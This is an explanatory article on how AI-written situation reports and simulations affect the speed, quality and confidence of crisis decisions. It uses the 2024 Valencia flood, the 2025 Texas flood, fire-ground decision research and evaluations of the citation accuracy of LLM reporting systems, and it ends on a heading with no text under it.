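# AI situation reports and simulations in crisis decisions: speed, decision quality and overconfidence

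## What is a crisis decision, and where do AI reports and simulations enter it?

A crisis decision is a choice with high stakes, incomplete information and a deadline set by events. Examples include ordering an evacuation, responding to a missile launch and shutting down a hospital network during a cyberattack. Decision-makers usually rely on situation reports and forecasts rather than raw facts. A situation report is a short, regularly updated account of what has happened, who is affected and what responders are doing. Decision-makers then choose among courses of action, which are options that staff have worked out, including the means, timing and risks of each. AI systems now supply reports, forecasts and courses of action. Large language models, which learn from text and write in ordinary language, draft reports and propose options, while other models simulate storms, floods and crowds.

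### One decision from signal to execution

On 29 October 2024, torrential rain flooded the province of Valencia in eastern Spain. The flood killed 230 people, according to *Un alto cargo de la Generalitat desmiente a Pradas* (El País, 2026). An investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has since reconstructed what happened in the regional crisis room that evening, almost minute by minute. Her rulings are part of an open criminal case and are not a verdict.

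The signals began early. The state weather agency raised its warning to red at 07:36, and all day the river-basin authority emailed flow readings to the regional government. Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024), later published the list. In the Poyo ravine, a normally dry riverbed, the flow was 264 cubic metres a second at 11:40, 120 at 13:20 and 28.7 at 15:50. At 18:40 it was 1,686. For the two and a half hours between the last two emails the ministry lists no flow reading for the ravine at all, only alerts about heavy rain on it and on the town of Chiva, upstream. (The ministry has a stake in this, since politicians still dispute who warned whom.)

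A situation report is meant to turn those numbers into a picture of the emergency. The emergency coordination centre, known as the Cecopi, met at 17:00 under Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and accounts of what its members knew conflict. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that the emergency line took 2,438 calls between 17:00 and 18:00 and that its overwhelmed technicians failed to tell their superiors about the ravine. *La jueza de la dana constata que el Cecopi conoció las inundaciones* (Levante-EMV, 2026) reports that the judge disagrees. She holds that videos of the ravine were circulating in the room by 19:00, that the people there knew about the calls, and that "paralysis" in deciding caused the delay. AI software that sorted the calls might have helped if Ara is right, but on the judge's account the Cecopi already had the information and did not act on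 it.

The forecast was correct but a poor guide for planning. In a special notice that day, the weather agency wrote that rain would probably exceed 150 to 180 mm locally in 12 to 24 hours. AEMET's *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024) records 772 mm at the Turís gauge, so anyone who planned for 180 mm planned for less than a quarter of what fell there. At 18:05 the basin authority issued a second projection, declaring that the Forata dam was in danger of failing. Ara reports that worry about the dam led officials to neglect the ravine.

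Three texts for a mass phone alert then came up, each a different course of action. *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?* (Ferrer, 2026) sets out the judge's chronology. At 17:45 Jorge Suárez, the deputy director of emergencies, read out a message that told people to get to high places immediately. At 18:38 a technician proposed telling them to stay at home. By 19:08 the draft told them to avoid travelling. The choice was slow. Pradas had suspended the meeting at 18:00 to think the options over, and she doubted that she could lawfully confine people, although Suárez assured her that she could. She eventually photographed the text on a screen and gave the order, "adelante" (go ahead). A technician working from home carried it out in only 2 minutes and 36 seconds, cancelling another message and validating and sending the final one, which reached phones at 20:11.

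Decision time runs from the first signal to the order, and it includes the time people spend checking reports and options. In Valencia, its length depends on which signal is counted as the first. The alert was sent 88 minutes after the email about the 1,686 reading and more than twelve hours after the red warning. The judge thinks it could first have gone out at 17:20, 171 minutes before it was sent, according to El Periódico (2026), in *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas*. El País, drawing on witnesses, puts the first discussion of the alert at 19:00, 71 minutes before it was sent. Anyone who claims that a tool has halved decision time therefore needs to state the starting point. The dispute also matters legally. In October 2026 the judge saw "clear indications" that Pradas and her deputy Emilio Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, as reported by RTVE (2026), in *La jueza de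 la dana ve "claros indicios"*.

The chain can also break between a decent forecast and the person who could act on it. Before dawn on 4 July 2025 the US National Weather Service warned part of Kerr County, Texas, of a flash flood. The warning went out at 01:14, an estimated 106 minutes before the river at Hunt reached flood stage, against a target of 65. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) traces what followed. Forecasters had emailed situation reports to their local partners at 14:22, 20:32 and 02:45. From about 03:38 they also tried to phone the county's emergency coordinator, and they got through at 06:19, more than an hour after the river crested at 37.5 feet. In that county 117 people died. A sharper flood model would not have got the phone answered. (It might have helped downstream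 at Kerrville, where the estimated lead time was only 26 minutes.)

### Four products, and the steps they serve

At the signals step, AI can transcribe and group emergency calls, compare them with gauge readings and flag any reading that does not fit. But gauge readings can be hard to interpret. MITECO's list gives flows for the river Magro of 37.8, 350, 16.35, 276.72 and 8.92 cubic metres a second in little more than two hours. The readings presumably come from different gauges, but the list does not name them, so a hurried reader or a language model could read almost any trend into the figures.

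Written reports are the product closest to what language models already do well. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that generates them from retrieved documents. Five humanitarian experts evaluated the output, and the developers concede that running costs limit real-time use. In *From Data to Decisions*, Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026) describe an "AI Situation Room" that scans sources, offers rival interpretations and attaches a confidence level to each judgement, with human analysts checking at critical stages. They say that pilots reduced overload, but their abstract gives no supporting figures. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares AI reports with human-written ones and presents its own system more cautiously, as a means of evaluation rather than an autonomous reporter. Its title refers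 to the worry that a report can have something under every heading and still not rest on evidence.

Simulations of physical hazards estimate what will happen next. At 16:15 in Valencia, an accurate situation report would have described the Poyo ravine as subsiding. The rain alerts for Chiva started at 16:26, and a model that turned that rain into river flow might have shown the flood wave before any gauge did. Developers now claim that their models are fast enough to do this. The Xi'an University of Technology team behind a flood model called GAST says it computes a flood over more than 3 million grid units within 30 seconds and keeps errors in key quantities within 15 percent, according to *Climate Gambit* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Google's *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) claims warnings of up to 24 hours for urban flash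 floods, seven days for river floods and 15 days for cyclones. Both sets of figures come from the developers, but they can at least be checked, because floodwater leaves marks that show how high it rose.

Simulations of human behaviour have no such mark. The model plays residents, crowds or an adversary to help the user predict what they will do. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) followed a university emergency team that had to decide, among other things, which exits to prioritise under different threats and how to word announcements that steer a crowd. The team had relied on experience, discussion and after-action reports, and had not routinely used simulation. If the team rewrites an announcement because simulated students misunderstood it, the team may never learn whether real students would have. Some systems also don't clearly separate natural events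 from human behaviour. *What Will Happen Next* (2026) proposes a system in which large models simulate an emergency and deduce how it may develop. A user would want to know which parts of the output rest on physics.

AI systems can propose courses of action as well as describe the situation. A system might draft three evacuation plans with timings and risks, or help commanders match forces to targets, as military platforms such as the US Maven Smart System do. These proposals can fail in ways that reports cannot. A plan may be bad even if every fact in it is right, or the best plan may be missing from the list.

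AI has less to do in the last three steps. It can rank options or argue against the favourite, but experienced commanders often take the first workable option they recognise (psychologists call this recognition-primed decision) and may not need a ranking. It can also draft and translate the order. People in the Valencia room spent time on wording, replacing the Valencian "tipus" with "tipo", and the judge counts this among the causes of delay, although those responsible testified that it took only minutes. AI could save little time in execution, which took 2 minutes and 36 seconds, about 1.5 percent of the 171 minutes the judge counted.

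### Rehearsal and live use

Staff can use the same simulation in a planning exercise and during a real flood, but evidence from the exercise does not necessarily apply to the flood. In an exercise, errors in the model harm no one, and staff have time to run it repeatedly, question its results and consult a hydrologist. A real-time simulation runs during the crisis on current data that may be late or faulty, and its results are useless if they arrive after the order has been given.

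Running simulations during a crisis is a form of "urgent computing", which participants in the DECIDE workshop, a meeting of US scientists, officials and industry experts in March 2025, defined as computing under strict limits of time and quality to support a decision with the required confidence within a set interval. They treated regular exercises with well-defined scenarios separately, as the groundwork for such tools. One technique on their agenda combines preparation with live use by computing approximate solutions in advance and updating them as new data arrive. GAST is also used in both ways. Its lead developer, Hou Jingming, likens it to a drill before an exam, and his team reruns it whenever the weather forecast changes.

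### Confidence and the ways of misplacing it

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove true. If an analyst or an AI system makes ten statements during a flood, such as "the bridge will be under water by noon", and gives each a 90 percent chance, about nine should prove true. If only seven do, the statements were overconfident, meaning that the stated confidence was higher than the accuracy.

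The Brier score measures this error. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower is better. Each of the seven true statements adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three false ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, which over ten statements gives a score of 0.25. Had the speaker said 70 percent each time, the squared differences would have been 0.09 and 0.49, and the score 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent each time would also score 0.25, so in this example overconfidence cancelled the whole benefit of the speaker's knowledge.

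A speaker who says 70 percent for each of ten statements, seven of them true, is calibrated but gives no hint which three are wrong. One who gave 95 percent to the seven true statements and 5 percent to the three false ones would score 0.0025. A serious test needs many more than ten statements, because a perfectly calibrated speaker who says 90 percent each time will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7 percent of the time. Overconfidence also shows up in ranges that are too narrow, as when a forecaster gives ten ranges for the river's peak, each at 90 percent confidence, and the peak falls within only six of them.

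Leaders can also trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a duty officer might dismiss a mayor's call about a flooded street because the dashboard shows no alarm. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. A mayor whose flood model raised one false alarm in spring might judge the risk in autumn by looking at the river, even though the model's predictions have been more accurate for ten years.

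Which of these mistakes a leader is making depends partly on the model's validated range, the conditions under which someone has compared its outputs with what happened. Before 2024, the most rain that AEMET's network had recorded in an hour was 159 mm. If a flood model had been checked only against rain up to that rate, a leader would have been prudent to distrust it at Turís, where 185 mm fell in an hour, because that was outside its validated range.

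### Three separate questions

If they hold up, GAST's figures of thirty seconds and 15 percent show how fast and accurate the tool is, but they are not evidence about the people who read its maps.

An AI report that arrives an hour sooner doesn't speed up the decision if decision-makers spend that hour on legal doubts, or if checking the report takes as long as writing it by hand. In the slides *What Fast Decisions Depend On* (2026), Adrian Wolfberg, a consultant who has worked with military and intelligence leaders, lists preparation, shared language and organisational support among the things that speed depends on. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but both floods are consistent with it.

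To tell whether a decision is better, researchers have to judge it by what the people making it could have known at the time, since a bad choice can turn out well by luck. They also have to assess quality separately from speed. In Valencia, sending the 19:08 wording at once would have saved an hour. On the judge's account, it would still have been the wrong message, because it told people to avoid travelling when many of them were in streets where no rain was falling and needed to go upstairs.

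## How do experienced leaders decide under time pressure, and when does speed help?

Fire officers seldom compare options the way the officials in Valencia did when they spent part of the evening weighing three texts for one phone alert. When the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began interviewing fire officers in 1985, they suspected that time pressure limited commanders to comparing two options. They reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) that the officers mostly considered only one option and did not feel that they were making decisions at all.

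### One option at a time

The team interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 incidents that had tested them. Nearly all were fires. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked what he had considered, and how long he had taken, at every point where he could have acted differently. At 127 of these 156 decision points (81 percent), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that usually goes with it. Officers compared options at 18 points and had to invent a course of action at 11. By their own estimates, 78 percent of the choices took less than a minute.

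Klein's recognition-primed decision model has three steps. First, the commander recognises the situation as typical, which brings to mind a goal, the cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual first action. He then imagines carrying out that action in the current setting. Finally, he gives the order if the action would work, adjusts it if it would nearly work, or moves on to the next most usual action if it would fail.

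One officer chose a rescue method in less than a minute by considering options one at a time, without comparing any two side by side. He had arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman hung from the supports of a sign while two of his crew held her arms and legs. The standard harness fastens from the front, but she was face down, and he imagined turning her and saw that it would endanger both her and the crew. He then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same problem, and of other ways to use the strap, but none was simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally he remembered that the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder buckles from behind, and he ordered it.

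A commander who recognizes a situation also knows what to expect, so a surprise can be the most useful cue he gets. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and hosed what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had little effect, and the place was getting intensely hot and very quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and within a minute of his order the floor collapsed. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water no longer fit together as they should.

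The evidence consists of officers' memories, some of them more than five years old, and the team presented its model as a hypothesis. When officers could think of no alternative to what they had done, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one. The team also studied how officers chose but did not assess whether they chose well. In the overpass rescue, the ladder belt was made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped through it. She fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, an option he had not considered.

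The estimate of less than a minute also covers only the choice of action, not the time officers spent working out what was going on. Klein and colleagues considered that assessment the most important part of many decisions. One officer went down into a restaurant's lower basement to find the fire, ran back up several flights of stairs for his hose crew and then had to lead them all the way down. A tool that located the fire might have saved him minutes, while one that chose his action faster would have saved seconds.

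### Where recognition fails

When a tank ruptured at an oil and gas pumping station, the burning oil sent up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, but none had seen anything like it, and the site had no water and very little foam. The chiefs made almost no progress for two days and took the third day off to plan. "Our heads were like stone," said the commander. The fire burned for a week, and they contained it largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. Officers compared options at 8 or more of the 22 decision points in this fire, compared with 10 of 134 in the other incidents. They deliberated because the fire matched no pattern they knew, and deliberating helped them little until consultants who recognized the pattern arrived.

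An unfamiliar event is more dangerous when it looks familiar, because nothing prompts the commander to stop and think. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fertiliser depot that caught fire in West, Texas, in 2013. The crews attacked the fire as they would any other building fire, and ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several firefighters. The paper is inconsistent about what the crews knew. In one place it says that they knew of the chemical but not how quickly it could explode, and in another that information about it was not readily available. A situation report listing what was on the site could have saved them if they lacked that information, but if they already knew about the chemical, they needed someone to explain the danger.

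Intuition also needs feedback. A fire officer who aims water at what he thinks is the seat of a fire expects the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. If it stays dark, he learns that he was wrong while he still remembers why he aimed there, and he gets this kind of feedback many times over a career. A regional minister may order only one evacuation in her life. If the river doesn't flood, she can't easily tell whether she misjudged the danger or took a sensible precaution against a one-in-five risk. Years in office may make her more confident without improving her judgment. Klein's model therefore fits the fire officer better than the minister.

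### Careful and panicked search

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann had described a different ideal in *Decision Making* (1977). Their "vigilant" decision-maker surveys goals and alternatives, looks for information even when it may be unwelcome, weighs the costs of each course and plans for setbacks. On their account, people search this way when they see serious risks in every course, still hope to find a better one and believe they have time to look for it. People who think time has run out become "hypervigilant", jumping between alternatives and seizing on whatever promises immediate relief. People who lose hope of a better option tend to put the decision off or pass it to someone else.

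If Janis and Mann are right, a forecast of when the water will arrive could help even if it changes none of the options, because people would know how long they have to think. Some experimental evidence suggests that stress damages some skills more than others. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient. Under high stress they still carried out the checklist steps they had rehearsed, but they communicated less well, recalled less of the case and got lower ratings overall.

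By Janis and Mann's standard, most of Klein's officers were careless, since they left out alternatives and never compared drawbacks. But the officers had only seconds to decide, while a president in a diplomatic crisis may have days. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) checked US decision-making in 19 international crises between 1945 and 1975 for seven symptoms of a defective process, such as overlooking alternatives or failing to plan for setbacks. Defective procedure tended to go with worse outcomes for US interests and more international conflict.

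Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the best documented of the 19 cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He argued that the study's sources looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he questioned both its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Rescoring one crisis out of 19 would probably not overturn the result. Welch's objection is stronger as a point about method, because if the sources were incomplete for the crisis that scholars know best, they are unlikely to be better for the other 18.

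Scholars still disagree about how well President Kennedy's advisers worked during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Janis admired their process, but *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a conference paper, argues that they relied throughout on faulty premises about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. A group that searches carefully can be rated highly for its procedure even if it starts from a false premise.

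*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) supports the findings of Herek and colleagues. Schafer and Crichlow coded the decision process themselves from case studies of 31 cases from 1975 to 1993, and had 21 foreign policy experts score the outcomes. The structure of the group and its handling of information were both related to the outcome, while features of the situation mattered very little. This weakens the rival explanation that easy crises allow both careful procedure and good outcomes. Hindsight may still have biased the coding, since anyone who codes a process from published histories is likely to know how the crisis ended. Careful procedure probably helps heads of government who have days to decide, but these studies provide little evidence about decisions made in forty seconds.

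### When nobody commits

Careful search can also go on too long. In *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents* (2019), the psychologists Power and Alison describe decision-makers who want to act but face only bad options. They loop between assessing the situation, generating options and evaluating them until the chance to act has gone. This decision inertia differs from simple avoidance because people work hard at the decision. Power and Alison's earlier study, *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences* (2017), drew on interviews with 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders.

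The University of Liverpool's *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (2019) gives the Grenfell Tower fire in London as an example. Fire officials feared that residents would die if they stayed in their flats and might be hurt or killed if they tried to leave. They took too long to tell people to get out, and 72 people died. The article adds that officials were slow to realise the fire was out of control, which sounds more like failed recognition than inertia. The two are hard to separate in hindsight. They are also hard to separate in Valencia, where Pradas suspended the meeting to think over her options, because accounts conflict about what she knew.

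The evidence that deadlines help comes from a two-day training exercise. In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) observed 194 people from 14 agencies respond to two simulated plane crashes, one into a residential tower and the other into a power station. Each agency had its own room and sent its messages through a logged system. Five experts who had taken no part in the exercise identified six issues that the agencies needed to settle together. For each issue, the researchers counted the messages that concerned another agency and those that stayed within the sender's own.

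| Issue | Deadline? | More than two agencies? | Clear goal from senior commanders? | Messages between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources | No | Yes | No | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Casualty triage | No | Yes | No | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Failed communication channels | Yes | Yes | No | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Evacuation from possibly toxic smoke | Yes | Yes | No | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Location of a reception centre | No | No | Yes | 13 of 22 (59%) |
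| Handover to the local authority | No | No | Yes | 14 of 18 (78%) |

Among the factors the researchers coded, the first four issues differ only in whether they had a deadline. On the two issues with deadlines, 16 of 28 messages were between agencies, compared with 18 of 66 on the two without. Because the comparison covers only four issues, Alison and colleagues say they cannot conclude that deadlines caused the difference. The counts also measure messages rather than decisions, and the researchers found that messages between agencies on the two issues with deadlines did not lead to action. Fradera (2015), in *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, reports that "successful action" was more likely under time pressure, which is more than these data can support.

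Clear goals seem to be another remedy. The agencies coordinated well on the reception centre and the handover, although neither had a deadline. In both cases, the senior commanders had said what they wanted and who was to do it. Only two agencies were involved, which must have made coordination easier. A goal need not be ambitious. Power and Alison (2017), in *How multi-agency teams made decisions in a simulated terror attack*, suggest that teams that aim for the "least worst" outcome might adapt and decide faster. A leader whose staff keep deliberating without reaching a decision should probably give them a clear goal first, and then a deadline if events haven't already set one.

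### What an hour is worth

Simple arithmetic shows where a deadline should fall. Suppose evacuating a town does 10 units of harm, counting money, injuries and disruption on one scale. A storm has a 0.2 probability of hitting, and would do 100 units of harm if people were still there. Doing nothing therefore leads to 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm on average. If the mayor can't learn anything more, she should evacuate at once, since that does only 10.

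Now suppose a perfect forecast will arrive later. If the mayor waits for it, she will evacuate only if the storm is coming, but people will leave late, perhaps on flooded roads, which adds a loss of L. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (10 + L), or 2 + 0.2L, which is less than 10 only if L is below 40. If a faster model delivered the same forecast immediately, the expected loss would be 2.

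| Choice | Average cost if L = 5 | Average cost if L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now without a forecast | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the perfect forecast | 3 | 14 |
| Get the perfect forecast at once | 2 | 2 |
| Get a forecast at once that misses a tenth of hits | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Speed helps most when leaving late is dangerous. At L = 60, the instant forecast saves 8, because the mayor's best alternative is to evacuate now at a loss of 10. At L = 5, it saves only 1, because she could have waited at a loss of 3.

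The same comparison shows how much accuracy a leader can give up for speed. If the instant forecast misses a tenth of hits, its cost rises to 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) = 3.8. At L = 60 the mayor still does much better with it, but at L = 5 it would be better to wait for the slower, perfect forecast. In general, a miss rate of m adds 18m to the cost. At L = 5 the instant forecast therefore beats waiting only if it misses fewer than one hit in 18, while at L = 60 it could miss four in ten and still beat evacuating without a forecast. False alarms matter less here, since evacuating for a tenth of the storms that turn away would add 0.8.

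The mayor can also turn the threshold into a deadline. If the penalty for leaving late grows by 10 an hour, a forecast due in three hours is worth waiting for, with a loss of 8, but one due in five hours is not, with a loss of 12. Nobody knows the penalty for leaving late, L, exactly, but staff can often tell whether it is nearer 5 or 60. A coastal town with three days' notice of a hurricane has time to wait. In the Poyo ravine, where the flood rose in less than three hours, the penalty must have climbed steeply.

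All these savings depend on the mayor acting as soon as the forecast arrives. If she waits until L has reached 60, her cost with the instant forecast is 14, the same as with the slow one, and she would have done better to evacuate without any forecast.

### Many options for someone who considers one

Klein and colleagues predicted from their interviews that commanders under time pressure would ignore computer aids that offer options, or perform worse with them, and would perform better with aids that help them understand the situation. They did not test this. Nearly four decades later, Kern and colleagues write that emergency services still make limited use of decision-support systems at the scene, partly because designers assume that officers analyse and compare. The limited use fits the prediction, but clumsy or expensive software would also explain it.

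Extra options take time to read, and in the storm example that time raises L. Once the storm is certain, looking for a plan that makes the evacuation cheaper by 3 is worthwhile only if the search adds less than 3 to the penalty for leaving late. A language model can write ten plans in seconds, but someone still has to check that each plan is workable, for example that the bridges on its route are open.

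For an experienced commander, a better tool would simulate the action he already has in mind and show him where it goes wrong, as Klein's officers did in their heads. It could also track what should be happening and warn him if, for example, the smoke is still dark after a minute. Other options are worth showing when his own have failed. The officer on the overpass could have used a one-line reminder about rope, but not a ranked list of ten options.

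A minister facing her first flood is closer to the chiefs at the pumping station. She has no reliable first option, so a short list of options with reasons might help her as the consultants helped them, provided the list is good. It might also increase inertia, because a tool that gives her three bad options and explains the risks of each adds to the negative consequences she has to go over. None of these studies tested such a list, but it should at least include the goal, the least bad option and the point at which waiting becomes the worst choice.

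The timing of an AI system's options may matter as much as their number. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestions when they had little time to look at the problem first. If a list of options appears before the commander has sized up the fire, he could rely on it instead of using his experience to recognize the situation.

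## How accurate are AI-written situation reports?

AI systems write situation reports in several steps, and each step can lose or distort a fact. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Ivan Decostanzi, Yelena Mejova and Kyriaki Kalimeri, December 2025) describes one system in enough detail to trace a fact through those steps.

Suppose a flood hits the north of a country on a Monday, and news outlets report 30 deaths. On Friday an aid worker writes in a bulletin that the death toll is 300, but adds that nobody has confirmed the count. A good situation report for the minister that evening would include the new figure and the fact that it is unconfirmed.

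### Following one death toll through the system

The system starts with documents about one country from one week, so it includes both figures. It splits the documents into four-sentence passages and groups those with similar meanings. If the aid worker's caveat is in the fifth sentence, it ends up in a different passage from the figure. The grouping method also sets aside passages that resemble few others as noise. This removes junk, but it could also remove the only bulletin from a valley cut off by the flood.

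Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes questions about each group of passages, such as how many people have died. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then filters out questions that are vague, political, about the distant future or about another country. In a test on 200 questions, it rejected about 24 percent of those the developers would have kept, and the system never answers rejected questions. Experts disagree about what belongs in a situation report. Of three who rated the remaining questions, one considered 95 percent of them important and another only 67 percent.

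To answer a question, the system rewords it in several ways, searches for passages that match each version and merges the ranked results. The developers don't describe any preference for newer passages, so a figure of 30 from Monday could rank above a figure of 300 from Friday. Gemini then writes an answer from the passages and cites them. It may combine two passages into a claim that appears in neither, or invent something, as Microsoft's Copilot did when it added a football match that never happened to a West Midlands Police report.

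Gemini sometimes cites the wrong passage, so another program then tries to correct the citations. It gives each passage a score of 0.8 × J + 0.2 × C. J is the number of distinct words that the claim and the passage share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. C measures how close the passage is in meaning to the original question.

Suppose Gemini has correctly written "The flood killed 300 people in the north", and an outdated passage reads "The flood killed 30 people in the north". The two sentences share six of their eight distinct words, so J is 0.75 and contributes 0.60 to the score. Another passage reads "Officials put the death toll in the north at 300". It and the claim share only four of their twelve distinct words, so J contributes 0.27. Even if C were 0 for the outdated passage and 1 for the other, the outdated passage would score higher, 0.60 to 0.47, and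 a minister's aide who followed the citation to check the death toll would find 30 instead of 300.

Finally, GPT-4o condenses the answers into summaries, and a separate step writes an executive summary from the passages that the answers used. The developers tell GPT-4o to keep the citations, but they describe no safeguard for preserving words such as "unconfirmed". The minister may read only the executive summary, which can't draw on a passage that no answer used.

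### What 76 percent means

Decostanzi and colleagues tested the system on 1,117 documents about 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan, Hurricane Beryl in Jamaica and the war in Sudan. About a dozen annotators read 130 of its answers, ten for each event. They judged 86.3 percent of the answers relevant, but an answer counted as relevant if it addressed the question, even if it was wrong.

The annotators also checked 1,146 citations. Citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, was 76.3 percent, counting only full support. The results below are scaled to a report with 50 citations.

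| Does the source support the statement? | Share of citations | Citations out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 76.3% | 38 |
| Partly | 5.9% | 3 |
| Not at all | 17.8% | 9 |

About 12 of the 50 citations therefore lack full support. (The paper is inconsistent about how many offer no support. Its running text says that 86 percent offer at least some, which would leave 7 with none instead of 9.) Results for whole claims were almost the same. The cited passages together fully supported 76.4 percent of the 983 claims.

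A statement can be true even if its citation fails. When the developers sorted the errors by hand, they classed 5.1 percent of citations as incorrect, 4.5 percent as inferred, 4.3 percent as unnecessary and 3.0 percent as hallucinations. An inferred claim follows from the sources only if the reader interprets or combines them, while a hallucination is invented content.

Readers can't tell which statements are fully supported by their citations without opening the sources. If a minister acts on five statements with one citation each, the chance that all five have full support is 0.763⁵, or about 26 percent, if errors are independent. The chance may be lower if she reads only the executive summary, because the annotators checked the longer answers and the developers give no such count for the summary.

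People did the grading behind these headline figures, but models did some of the other grading. For example, GPT-4o-mini helped choose the settings for grouping passages, and the developers tested a model for grading relevance. It rated as relevant 97.1 percent of the answers that people found relevant, but people rejected about three in ten of the answers it rated relevant. These figures must come from a different sample than the 86.3 percent, because otherwise the model would have rated more answers relevant than there were in total. The model was lenient, and a developer who relied on it alone would overrate the system.

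Four analysts from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and a specialist from Data Friendly Space, which supplied the documents, compared the system's reports with those of two other systems without knowing which system had written each one. Three of the four experts who gave an overall ranking ranked this system first. None of the three systems earned strong ratings for reliability. The study did not score human-written reports in the same way, so it does not show whether 76 percent is better or worse than what tired staff achieve when working at night.

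### What the reports leave out

An earlier system gives a better idea of how much editing a first draft needs. *SmartBook* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a model to write reports on the war in Ukraine from news articles, and an experienced intelligence analyst edited 94 of the summaries to a professional standard. The analyst left 15 percent of them unchanged and mostly added text to the rest, with insertions of 49.6 percent and deletions of 2.3 percent.

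The same analyst found inaccurate information in 18.6 percent of summaries, though the developers take the low deletion rate as a sign that the drafts are a sound foundation. Correcting a serious error can require very little editing, since changing a death toll from 30 to 300 adds one character and deletes nothing.

More than half of the summaries were incomplete, which the analyst defined as leaving out important information from the passages given to the model. This weakens Gangi Reddy and colleagues' suggestion that the incompleteness can be seen as caution, since the system does not overreach when it has little data. Omissions are also harder for a leader to catch than mistakes. Someone who knows the area may notice a wrong road number, but nothing in the summary would alert them to a closed road that it never mentions.

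CrisisFACTS, a competition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested omission more directly. Teams built systems that turned tweets, Facebook and Reddit posts and news into a daily list of facts about a disaster. The organisers pooled the top 32 facts from each entry and merged near-duplicates (Buntain, Horne and colleagues, *CrisisFACTS 2023*). NIST's assessors then marked facts in the pool as useful, poor, redundant or "lagged" (already covered in an earlier day's summary).

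The entries found only a small share of the useful facts. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) reports a score of about 16 out of 100 for its own system, which used a Llama model, and about 8 for the average entry. The scores were low partly because the summaries were short. On the busiest day of one event, assessors marked 507 facts as useful, so a list of 32 single facts could cover at most 6 percent of them. Responders don't need all 507 facts, but they do need a 32-fact list to include the most important ones.

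Language models seem to have particular trouble with long material. In *Crisis2Sum*, Seeberger and Riedhammer tested several on CrisisFACTS data and found that they tended to fail at long, informative summaries. Pereira (2023) described a GPT-3 system whose summaries covered more than any other entry in the 2022 round but were very repetitive.

These models are old by now, and even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from before 2026. Newer ones will probably cite more accurately and leave out less. SmartBook's scores are weak evidence of this. In the original study, an automatic checker put its citation precision at 64.7 percent. When Decostanzi and colleagues rebuilt it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 81 percent of its citations gave at least partial support. But the second figure counts partial support and comes from different documents, so the newer model may explain only part of the increase.

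The source documents can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. Kbah and Gralla, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Logistics Information Extraction*, gave ChatGPT the narrower task of reading 40 reports on a cyclone in Africa and the earthquake in Turkey and Syria, and listing which airports, roads, ports and stores were usable. Experts had found 396 such facts in the reports. In reports that dealt only with logistics, ChatGPT found 75 to 80 percent of the facts the experts had found, and a similar share of its statements matched the experts' list. Its results varied widely on broad UN reports. Switching between versions of ChatGPT made little difference, but showing it an example from the same set of reports helped. An agency could therefore gain more by writing clearer reports than by buying a newer model, at least for this task.

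### Errors that a citation check misses

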